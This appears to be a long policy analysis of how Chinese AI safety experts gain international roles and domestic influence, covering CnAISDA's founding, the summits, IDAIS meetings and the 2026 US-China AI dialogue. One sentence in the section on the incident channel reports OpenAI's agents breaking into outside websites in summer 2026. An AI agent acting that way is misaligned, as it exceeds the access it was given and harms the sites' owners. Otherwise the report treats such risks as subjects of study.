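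That is at most a tendency. Wang signed the 2024 Manhattan Declaration, in which scientists called for global cooperation on AI's risks, and he has argued that countries should discuss AI's opportunities within a framework of risk. All 40 members share responsibility for an annual report on the evidence, so Song and Wang will encounter the research on loss of control whatever their background.

### Foreign governments and the summits

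A government that hosts a summit can decide whether to invite China. Britain's invitation to China for the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, caused a row inside the governing Conservative Party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged Rishi Sunak to withdraw it, arguing that Beijing sees AI as a tool of state control. Sunak answered that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

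China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, to Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and signed its declaration on AI risks. Britain also invited the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading AI companies to test new models before release.

A Chinese vice premier attended France's summit in Paris in February 2025, where CnAISDA also made its debut. Hosts can choose which academy or ministry to invite, but they usually can't choose which official it sends.

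### Scientists who invite each other

Britain also launched the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit. The report reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Governments nominate the members of its advisory panel, and Zeng was China's nominee for the first full edition, published in January 2025. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers, who do not need a government's nomination.

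Zeng's seat gave Beijing a formal connection to the report, and Chinese specialists do use the report. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, cited it in an essay on relations with Washington. The think tank used it to argue that AI capabilities were advancing rapidly and that their risks had become a global issue, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). The report is public, however, so the think tank's staff could have found it without Zeng.

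IDAIS depends less on governments. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell convened its first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house. Zeng was among those who signed its statement. Around the same time, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue co-wrote an article on managing extreme AI risks with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* cites the meeting and the article as evidence that prominent Chinese and Western scientists agreed on the risks of frontier AI and on policies to reduce them.

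Further meetings took place in Beijing in March 2024, Venice that September and Shanghai in July 2025. Fu and Xue, who both have direct access to ministries, joined from the Beijing meeting onwards. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) also lists Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company StepFun, and researchers from Shanghai AI Lab among the Chinese signatories in Shanghai. Brian Tse of Concordia AI signed too, so the group was reporting on a meeting in which it had a part.

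The conveners invite people who already take extreme risks seriously. An IDAIS statement is therefore good evidence of what Yao, Fu and Xue are willing to sign, but not of what Chinese AI researchers in general believe. Beijing probably doesn't object strongly to the meetings, since the organisers have twice held them in China and a former vice minister would be unlikely to keep signing the statements if it did.

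### The meetings that China hosts

When China hosts a forum, its officials decide who meets whom. The most important event it hosts is the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which several ministries organise with the city government. Premier Li Qiang opened it in 2024 and 2025, and Xi Jinping attended for the first time in July 2026. In 2025, one of the conference's main sessions dealt explicitly with safety for the first time. CnAISDA organised it, and Yao and Xue appeared there with Bengio and Hinton.

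Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, also met privately with officials during the 2025 visit, apparently his first to China. Before the conference he met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the 24-person Politburo. Yao also attended that meeting, along with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Craig Mundie, a senior adviser to Microsoft. During the conference Hinton met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and told him that AI must remain under human control.

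The official summaries do not record which dangers came up. Concordia AI thinks it likely that Hinton raised loss of control, because he spoke about it at length in public that week. The guess is reasonable, but Chen had good reason to receive a Nobel laureate at his city's flagship event whatever Hinton wanted to discuss. Yao's presence may be more interesting, because a Chinese scientist who arrives with a famous foreigner gets an hour with a Politburo member and a natural occasion to talk about safety.

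Non-governmental groups can also use the conference. Concordia AI brought Zhou and Xue together with Bengio and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's senior official for technology, at its 2026 safety forum there. Gill's office helped review applications for the UN scientific panel. People who choose members for international bodies tend to look first among people they have met, though nothing suggests that a meeting like this decides who gets a seat.

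The CAC also backs the World Internet Conference, which meets each autumn in Wuzhen. The conference's AI committee published a report on safety at the November 2025 meeting. Companies and standards specialists were prominent at the November 2026 meeting, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Debora Comparin, who co-chairs an initiative on trust in AI agents at the UN's telecommunications agency, argued there that Chinese and American firms could develop protocols and safeguards together with European partners. Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft exhibited alongside Chinese firms. An expert who wants to influence the CAC might do better to attend Wuzhen than Shanghai, but the foreigners there will probably discuss technical standards more than runaway AI.

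China and partner governments founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, a year after Li first proposed it. Li's proposal aimed to promote cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, and improve the coordination of governance. Xi repeated the idea at the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting, where he said the organisation would also work on technical standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Its members are countries, so governments will presumably choose their own representatives. This probably means more international posts for Chinese experts, but ones that depend on Beijing's approval in a way that an IDAIS invitation does not.

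### How sanctions and travel warnings close doors

The United States can make contact harder without meaning to stop it. In March 2025 its Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the Entity List, which bars companies from supplying listed organisations with American technology without a licence. The department said the academy had tried to develop large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes, which the academy denied. The academy had hosted the Beijing meeting of IDAIS a year earlier, and in 2019 it had published AI ethics principles that Zeng worked on.

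The listing allows American scientists to talk to people from the academy and read its papers, but it makes university lawyers nervous, particularly about joint technical work such as testing models, where a conversation can become sharing controlled technology. The restriction therefore most limits the exchanges that would teach Chinese specialists the most about foreign safety methods. It affects Fu and Xue much less because they work on policy.

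A dispute at NeurIPS, one of the largest academic conferences on machine learning, showed how quickly such rules can spread. In March 2026 its organisers said they could not accept papers from institutions under American sanctions, and referred to a database that covered many Chinese companies. The China Association for Science and Technology, an official body, responded that it would stop funding scholars to attend and would not count papers from the 2026 conference when assessing researchers. The organisers soon narrowed the rule to a much shorter list and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers.

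Chinese scientists kept their access, but the episode showed that Beijing can cut off that access itself. A young researcher whose funding depends on an official association can't easily ignore its boycott. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States. Someone like Yao can be less cautious than a junior colleague, which may be one reason the same senior people keep appearing at international forums.

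### Who speaks for China in the talks with Washington

Beijing fully controls its own side of the government dialogue with the United States. A former American official told ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China showed no interest when the Biden administration first proposed to discuss AI. He said China changed its mind after it realised that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that it would lose little by talking. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5* records that Xi and Biden announced a dialogue in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva the following May. Later in 2024 the two countries agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. They then held no formal talks on the risks of AI for about two years.

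Donald Trump revived the idea of official US-China talks on AI when he visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said talks could begin within four to eight weeks and should aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed AI's place on the leaders' agenda but acknowledged that former American officials had doubts about official talks.

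The first session took place in New York on 20 September, about four months after the announcement. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade negotiations, led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is a trade report with only one sentence on AI, at the end, and it names no other Chinese participant. The commerce ministry later called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

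The foreign ministry had taken the lead in Geneva. The change may have little to do with Chinese views on AI, since Trump gave the subject to his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and He Lifeng was already Bessent's counterpart. But it matters to experts such as Xue and Fu, because good relationships with diplomats help them less if the trade team writes the briefing papers.

Days after the New York session, Xi visited Washington. The two countries agreed to hold another round of talks in November and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry used only the term "AI".

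The incident channel is the part of the agreement closest to what the experts had asked for. Concordia AI, two Tsinghua centres, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups had held private workshops on AI crises in Shanghai in July 2025 and in Munich in February 2026. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the centre that Fu founded, proposed communication mechanisms for AI incidents in an article published on 12 May, the day before Trump arrived. She also warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The private talks may have prepared the official ones, but the order of events fits equally well with two governments that had hotlines for other dangers and wanted one for AI, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into outside websites that summer.

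Early in November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Xi and Trump discussed AI again on 19 November, when they met for about an hour in Shenzhen during the APEC summit. Xi called for more coordination against the safety risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

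It is less clear what happened to the November round. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published on 24 November, still describes it as scheduled for that month. In the commentary, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Xi and Trump expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

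He Lifeng is still the only Chinese participant identified in published accounts of the New York session. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Stephen Wu, an investor, said the hotline's value would depend on how the two sides define an incident and "who sits at each end", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If the talks turn to testing models, He's trade officials will need people who know how to test them. Zhou's laboratory and CAICT are the most likely sources, and if He invited their specialists, they would have a role in the talks that Fu and Xue don't have now.

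## How does an international role give an expert influence at home?

A seat on a UN panel can give a Chinese expert influence at home in five ways, though it carries no authority over any ministry in Beijing. The expert may learn of foreign ideas before officials do. Recognition abroad may raise the expert's standing at home. The government may need someone to represent China in a forum it wants to join. The expert can also point to foreign institutions as models for China to copy, and can quote China's international commitments to its officials.

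The best case for examining all five is the creation of CnAISDA, the network that China presents as its AI safety institute. Its founders gained a formal place in international talks, but by the summer of 2026 there was still no sign that they had gained any power over Chinese AI developers.

### Learning of an idea early

At a closed meeting, an expert can learn which proposals foreign governments take seriously and which they have quietly dropped. Back in Beijing, the expert explains this to officials who have no such contacts. If those officials are about to draft a rule, the expert's account may be the only one they have, and they are likely to use its terms.

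Some Chinese experts had this kind of opportunity in November 2024, at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. China was not a member, but individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions, according to *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. It is not clear what the experts told officials afterwards.

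The advantage of early knowledge is often small, because AI safety researchers publish so much of their work. AI Frontiers reported that when Shanghai AI Lab tested models for dangerous abilities in 2025, it used Inspect, a program from the British AI safety institute. Inspect is free to download, so the lab didn't need contacts in London to get it. The best sign that an expert's early knowledge had influenced an official text would be that the text repeated the expert's mistakes, since two people who read the same foreign source separately seldom misread it in the same way.

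### Recognition abroad

Officials who can't judge a scientist's work can still see from a UN appointment or a famous co-author that other people take him seriously. His university may then give him an institute to run, and a ministry that used to ignore his letters may ask him to a meeting.

Zeng Yi's career fits this pattern, but his standing at home may have helped him get his seat on the UN advisory body. He joined the body in October 2023, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which he directs, launched in September 2024. However, he had been on the science ministry's AI governance committee since 2019. Andrew Yao's case is also hard to interpret. Xi Jinping has praised him in a public letter, but for his scientific work, and Yao won his Turing Award long before he began warning about AI.

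A fair test would compare an expert's positions and invitations before and after the foreign appointment with those of a colleague of similar rank who had no such appointment. It would also have to allow for a loss of influence, because officials may trust an expert with American friends less when relations with the United States are bad.

### When the state needs a representative

A government sometimes wants a seat in an international forum before it has decided what to say there. If the other members are scientists or technical institutes, diplomats can't fill the seat alone. They need experts who know the subject and already know the foreign members, and China has few such experts in AI safety. The role gives these experts a title and a reason to see officials regularly. They can also ask for something in return, such as official backing for a new institute.

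The government may need the expert only to represent the country abroad, so an invitation to do so is weak evidence of influence at home. The evidence would be stronger if the government then paid the expert's organisation to do domestic work, or changed a domestic policy so that the expert had something to show foreign colleagues.

### An institution to copy

Officials find it easier to approve an institution that already exists elsewhere than to invent one. An expert who knows a foreign institution can describe what it does, how many people it employs and what went wrong in its first year, and can point out that China's rivals already have one. If this persuades officials that China needs such a body, the debate moves to who should run it.

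An institution copied from abroad may keep its foreign name but lose its main function, because each ministry will try to remove whatever threatens its own work. Features with no obvious domestic purpose suggest that officials copied a foreign model. If a Chinese body lists its tasks in the same terms as a British one, its drafters probably consulted the British list. The Chinese body's budget and legal powers then indicate how much of the model survived.

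### Promises made abroad

Once a vice minister has signed an international declaration, Chinese officials can safely repeat its wording. An expert can quote it in a briefing, and anyone who objects has to explain why China should not do what it has agreed to. This works best with specific promises. Unlike a general promise to make AI safe, which gives nobody a task, a promise to join a research network raises the question of who will join.

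Good evidence that a foreign commitment influenced policy would be a Chinese document that cites it as the reason for a decision, preferably a decision that a ministry had resisted, but such documents seldom become public. Foreign commitments also compete with domestic ones, and a Chinese ministry gives far more weight to a Party decision than to a summit communiqué.

### From Bletchley to Beijing

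CnAISDA's history begins at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes. The British institute planned to test, for example, whether a language model could help a novice launch a cyberattack. Singer and colleagues found that some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since at least the late 2010s, but before the summit they had no obvious institution to ask for.

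The world's press was there along with the Chinese delegation, so early knowledge can't have given anyone much of an advantage. The Bletchley Declaration may have been more useful. By signing it, China promised to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". Anyone who wanted a Chinese institute could have argued that such a network needed a Chinese member. But Singer and colleagues do not report anyone in Beijing making that argument.

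The idea came up in public seven months later, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in June 2024. Max Tegmark, a US-based physicist who campaigns on AI risk, spoke in a discussion of AI safety, and in response several Chinese panellists talked enthusiastically about a possible Chinese institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month.

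In July the Third Plenum, where the Party leadership sets out its economic and social plans, called for a system to supervise AI safety. The decision did not mention an institute or specify which risks the system should cover, but some people still took it as a sign that the leaders might approve an institute. The decision was probably more useful to them than the Bletchley Declaration, because ministries have to carry out Party decisions.

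### Rival bids in Beijing and Shanghai

Over the next few months, rumours spread that China would soon have a national institute, and several groups seem to have tried to become it. A Shanghai institute with a name similar to Beijing-AISI's had opened in July, two months before Beijing-AISI did. Websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. One, which the Internet Archive first recorded in September 2024, used the Chinese name that CnAISDA later took, but listed no people or organisations.

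Zeng made the most visible move in a speech at the United Nations that September, five months before CnAISDA launched. He showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name, and presented the network as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute.

Zeng's slide has two plausible explanations. The government may have already chosen the name and allowed him to mention it. Or Zeng may have been promoting his own plan, hoping that foreigners would start to treat it as official and that the government would then find it awkward to choose another. In the second case, he was using a foreign platform to seek a role at home, and he only partly succeeded. The network that emerged includes his employer, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and lists him among its experts, but it leaves out Beijing-AISI.

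Foreign institutes had their own interest in the outcome, because they didn't know whom to contact. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest (2024) searched public sources for Chinese bodies that already did the work of the British and American institutes in technical research and testing, standards, and international cooperation. They recommended five: CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI, TC260 and Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua. CAICT, for instance, had evaluated AI since 2018, and its tests included checks for "appeals for rights" in a model's answers, which may reflect a worry about loss of control.

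China therefore had most of the parts of an AI safety institute before it had one. Four of the five bodies later joined CnAISDA, Xue's institute as part of Tsinghua. The exception was TC260, the only one of the five whose main job is to write national standards. Its absence suited an organisation that was not going to set rules.

### The empty seat in San Francisco

By late 2024, the lack of an AI safety institute was hurting China diplomatically. China attended the Seoul summit in May but was not among the governments that agreed there to build a network of such institutes. When the network met in San Francisco in November, its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

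DigiChina collected explanations people gave privately for China's absence. The Chinese bureaucracy may have moved too slowly, or the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners. Chinese officials may also have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. If the last explanation is right, the network gave Beijing reasons both to create an institute and to wait.

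The government's need for a representative is the best-supported of the five mechanisms in this case. Singer and colleagues conclude that Beijing probably backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. Scientists who feared a catastrophe could support the same organisation for their own reasons. Officials needed those particular scientists because foreign institutes would have had much less reason to talk to a manager from an industry research centre than to Yao or Xue.

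Recognition abroad mattered here too, but mainly because it made the founders credible to foreigners. Yao, Xue and Fu Ying were already senior figures in China.

### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA first appeared publicly in early February 2025, in the official list of side events for the AI Action Summit in Paris. The list described it as the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute. Xue's institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the launch on 11 February, and the programme included Yao, Xue and Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT. A few sources date CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, perhaps because Singer and colleagues published their study that month.

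Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing was in Paris as Xi's special envoy, but the official delegation kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*. Fu did most of the publicity. In an article for the South China Morning Post, she wrote that the new body had government support and was China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The body's website did not mention her.

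In the same article, Fu defended open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. She conceded that they might be easier to misuse but argued that their openness helped people to find problems. This put her at odds with Yoshua Bengio, whose joint statements on AI risk she had signed. He has warned that releasing increasingly powerful open-source models could lead to catastrophe. Fu may well believe her argument, but it is also what one would expect from a person speaking for China, since Chinese companies are among the leading developers of such models.

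A document that the founders handed out in Paris shows the clearest sign of copying. They wrote that other countries' institutes were speeding up "evaluation, research, and standard setting", a list that largely matches the three tasks Britain gave its institute in 2023. The founders wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing AI, and the safety institutes to discuss common risks and share what worked. They also proposed that scientists and governments agree on red lines.

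In the English version of the document, the founders call for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while in the Chinese version they call only for early warnings. A threshold is a level of danger that somebody has to define and measure, so the English version is more demanding. The difference may be no more than a translator's choice, but it matters to anyone who wants to hold CnAISDA to the proposal.

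The document also cites the intergovernmental summits and scientists' joint statements as evidence that countries want to cooperate. This is the nearest thing on record to the founders using foreign commitments to justify a Chinese institution. But they did so in front of foreigners, after the institution existed, so it is weak evidence of how they persuaded officials in Beijing.

### Why China chose a network

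CnAISDA has eight members. Two are universities, Tsinghua and Peking. Four are research institutes: BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation. The other two, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), belong to the industry ministry, MIIT. Tsinghua is the centre of the network, and CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at the university.

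In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, and in October they reported in AI Frontiers that this had not changed. The British institute, by comparison, had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees.

By choosing a network, the government avoided several awkward decisions. A single institute in Beijing or Shanghai would have disappointed the other city. Placing it under one ministry would have given that ministry a claim to a field that several others also wanted to regulate. The government would also have had to decide whether CAICT, BAAI or Shanghai AI Lab was best at testing models, when each already had its own testing platform. In a network, all three could call themselves part of China's AI safety institute and continue their existing work. The government could also still assign the regulation of advanced models to another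 body later.

CCID's membership is harder to explain, because it had done little in international AI policy. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor industry association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support or advocate for industrial development. If it is there as an advocate, the scientists had to accept a partner whose job is to help the companies they worry about.

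Foreign governments had made it respectable to run an institute as a network of existing organisations. Canada had already divided its institute's work this way, and France and India did the same in January 2025. Neither France nor India mentioned the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI. CnAISDA's founders took the cheaper structure from the newer institutes but kept the concern with catastrophe that had led Britain and the United States to set up their own institutes.

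No published record shows officials comparing the bids and choosing a network. Singer and colleagues relied largely on interviews and Chinese documents, and people who helped to found an organisation have reason to describe it as their own achievement. The government may also not have cared enough to pay for an institute. Both explanations could be true, since rivalry between institutions explains why nobody won the bid, while indifference better explains why the network had no budget.

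### Safety first in English

CnAISDA's English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 ("China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), puts development first. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have wanted to emphasise safety to foreigners and development to Chinese readers. Both names fit the official line, since China's 2023 rules on generative AI direct regulators to give safety and development equal weight.

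The founders were less consistent about what to call the organisation. The Chinese word *wangluo* means network, and Fu called the organisation a network in her article. The founders may have used "Association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China had not joined.

The website is better evidence of CnAISDA's intended audience, which seems to have been foreign. In February 2025 the site was only in English, many of its links did not work, and it listed ten experts but not their roles. It still had no Chinese version that October. If CnAISDA had meant to advise Chinese companies or test their models, it would have had to tell them so in Chinese.

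### What has CnAISDA done since?

CnAISDA's first major public event after Paris was its safety session at the 2025 World AI Conference. Huo Fupeng, who directs a research centre under the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, said at the session that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI noted that no official had publicly confirmed this before. A month before the speech, Singer and colleagues had suggested that the NDRC might be the agency behind CnAISDA. Huo's speech fits that guess, although he did not say which part of the government he meant.

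The CnAISDA session also produced a revised set of safety pledges by Chinese companies. CAICT, which had first organised the pledges in 2024, continued to collect reports on how the companies were carrying them out.

Like CnAISDA, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance was a new body at the conference with a mission abroad. It was introduced at the opening ceremony and was to work on capacity building and policy coordination, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025). China can send people from that centre to talk to developing countries about using AI and leave CnAISDA to deal with the safety institutes.

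At the 2026 conference, CnAISDA organised a private evening workshop on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, held on 18 July and described in the hosts' account, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University, 2026). More than 70 people came, including science officials from foreign embassies and delegates from Britain, the United States, India and other countries. Yao told them that frontier AI posed three main kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion", which presumably means that people who rely on AI become worse at thinking for themselves.

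The agenda was more technical than the one in Paris. Participants discussed how to test models, how countries might recognise each other's safety standards, and what AI safety institutes should do. But the tests and benchmarks the speakers described came from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab. The hosts said that CnAISDA would continue to research evaluations and promote standards, and that it represented China in exchanges with foreign institutes. They did not mention a staff, a budget or a duty to inspect Chinese models.

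They also did not say that CnAISDA had joined the international network. In 2025, DigiChina had thought the launch might make membership possible, though it expected some countries to object.

### Who tests Chinese models?

The domestic work has gone to other organisations, or to CnAISDA's members under their own names. CAICT invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reported that in August 2026 CAICT was also preparing a centre to conduct AI ethics reviews and advise companies. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026) announced the capital's own new testing centre in March 2026.

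Singer and colleagues expected CnAISDA to matter mainly by raising the standing of its members. CAICT's role has grown, but it already had years of testing experience and a ministry's backing. Crediting CnAISDA would require evidence that CAICT obtained work because of its membership. Beijing-AISI, which has stayed outside the network, is a useful comparison. It acts as a safety institute for the capital's government and appears to test Chinese models too. Zeng's group has also developed ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests that covers catastrophic and existential risks.

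Two contributors to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) left Shanghai with different impressions. Paul Triolo thinks China is building a network of specialised organisations, of which CnAISDA is only one, so foreigners may have been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. Shanghai AI Lab develops the technical tools for testing models, while Xue's institute and Zeng's group in Beijing work out which risks to test for.

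Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab has legal authority to demand access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before its release, or that the lab's findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model. The lab also builds frontier models, so it would be judging its competitors.

People close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that "safety" still mainly meant controlling information. He concluded that proposals about loss of control of AI were unlikely to persuade the regulators, and that cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI had better prospects. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* similarly says that much of the academic debate seems to have had little influence on policy. Graylin's account need not contradict Triolo's. The scientists with foreign contacts have built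 up considerable expertise since 2023, but the officials who could make companies listen to them have other priorities.

CnAISDA's official status has not visibly changed since Huo's speech. In June 2026 the Asia Society counted it among China's "emerging technical networks". A foreign institute that wants to compare tests with China can also work directly with one of CnAISDA's members, as Singapore did when it worked with BAAI to look for weaknesses in AI systems.

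## How do experts' ideas reach China's top leaders?

Experts can reach China's top leaders by lecturing to the Politburo, writing confidential reports, advising through official committees or, in a few cases, exchanging letters with Xi Jinping. The Politburo lectures are the best documented of these channels, but probably not the most effective way to change a leader's mind. Several of Xi's recent remarks on AI risk resemble statements that Chinese scientists have signed or presented abroad. In most cases, though, the same words were already in official Chinese documents, some of which the scientists had helped to write.

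### Lectures to the Politburo

At a study session, the Politburo spends about two hours learning about one subject. An outside expert usually lectures for most of that time, then the members discuss the lecture and Xi speaks. Hu Jintao established the format soon after he became party leader in 2002, according to an anonymous writer for ChinaTalk. Technology is now the subject of roughly a quarter of the sessions, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023, according to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026).

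Party staff choose who gives a lecture, and experts cannot apply. The staff work on the text with the expert until it suits the leader's priorities. A professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 said he prepared for more than three months. There can be up to three dress rehearsals.

The Party does not publish the lectures that experts give to the Politburo. The Xinhua news agency publishes a short report that names the lecturer and summarises Xi's remarks. When Zheng Nanning addressed the Politburo on AI on 25 April 2025, Xinhua reported that he had made recommendations but did not describe them, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*.

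The Politburo has held two sessions devoted to AI. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University who also directs a Shenzhen laboratory with military ties, lectured at the first in October 2018, a little over a year after the State Council published its national AI plan. Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at the second, three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry with its R1 model.

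Most of Xi's reported remarks in April 2025 were about industry. He wanted China to make its own advanced chips and basic software, and to use AI across the economy. But he also said that AI brought "unprecedented" risks along with its opportunities. He called for faster work on laws and ethical guidelines, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. He ended with international cooperation, and said AI could be an "international public good".

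In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI said the leadership had never before called AI risks unprecedented. They also thought it unusual for such a document to include a whole paragraph on safety. In his 2018 letter to the first World AI Conference, Xi had written only of "new issues" in areas such as law, security and employment, according to *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026).

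### Do the lecturers tell leaders anything new?

ChinaTalk's writer thinks experts' ideas seldom reach China's top leaders. In the writer's view, the lecture sessions publicize what Xi has already decided, and Party staff choose lecturers who will say what he expects to hear.

A session in January 2026 supports this view. Yu Xiaohui, the president of CAICT, lectured on "future industries" such as quantum technology and nuclear fusion. In June, the Party journal *Qiushi* published Xi's remarks in full as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026). Xi made five numbered points and borrowed a phrase from a poem by Mao, so his staff almost certainly wrote the speech before Yu's lecture.

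If lecturers affect what Xi says, they probably do it during the months of preparation. The rehearsals let Party staff control the lecturer, but they also give a professor more time with people close to the leadership than he is likely to get any other way. No drafts are public, so it's impossible to tell how many of a lecturer's suggestions survive.

Xinhua's April 2025 readout of Xi's remarks contains neither the "intuitive intelligence" that Zheng had promoted nor the three challenges for AI that he had named for years: to learn without teachers, to perceive the world as people do, and to become self-aware. Xi did share Zheng's view that China should pursue basic research and applications together. But Zheng had called this "grabbing with both hands", which is close to a well-known slogan of Deng Xiaoping's, so Zheng may have been following the Party. Zheng had also warned that technology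 could cause disasters, a warning general enough to fit almost any speech about risk.

Helen Toner, who studies Chinese AI policy at Georgetown University, told DigiChina that she was struck by how little had changed. Xi did not mention large language models or artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Zheng does not work on either. She took the choice of lecturer as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in these newer developments.

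ChinaTalk's writer was more hopeful because both Gao and Zheng have spoken about AI's dangers. Gao co-wrote a 2021 paper on the security risks of AGI and spoke alongside Yoshua Bengio at Concordia AI's safety forum in Shanghai in July 2024. But the paper appeared three years after his Politburo lecture, so it can't be why Party staff chose him. None of the seven Chinese experts most prominent in international AI forums has lectured to the Politburo on AI. Xue Lan has lectured there three times, but on other subjects, most recently emergency management in 2019.

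The sessions are much better at spreading an idea that Xi has accepted. In May 2025 the Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) made the April readout compulsory reading for its staff and students. The optional readings included an essay by Gao, who had once lectured Xi on AI, on how to understand Xi's statements about the subject. The Party committee of Jishou University, in Hunan province, put the January 2026 speech first on its study agenda within twelve days of publication. Ministries use the remarks too, as when the industry ministry quoted a 2019 study session in its 2021 guidance on blockchain.

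When an expert's phrase appears in a readout, a very large number of officials have to repeat it, so even a small change to the text is worth a good deal of effort.

### Reports for officials only

Many more experts can write internal reference reports (*neican*), restricted briefings for officials. Xinhua's journalists have produced them since the early years of the People's Republic, and think tanks and large universities have their own series. A typical report takes a few pages to describe one problem and recommend a response. Editors and officials at each level decide whether to send it further up.

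A leader who reads a report may circle his name to show that he has seen it, or write a comment on it (*pishi*). He may use the comment to express approval in a few words or to tell a particular ministry to act, and the ministry then has to report back. The political scientist Wen-Hsuan Tsai described this practice in 2015 as a distinct way of making policy.

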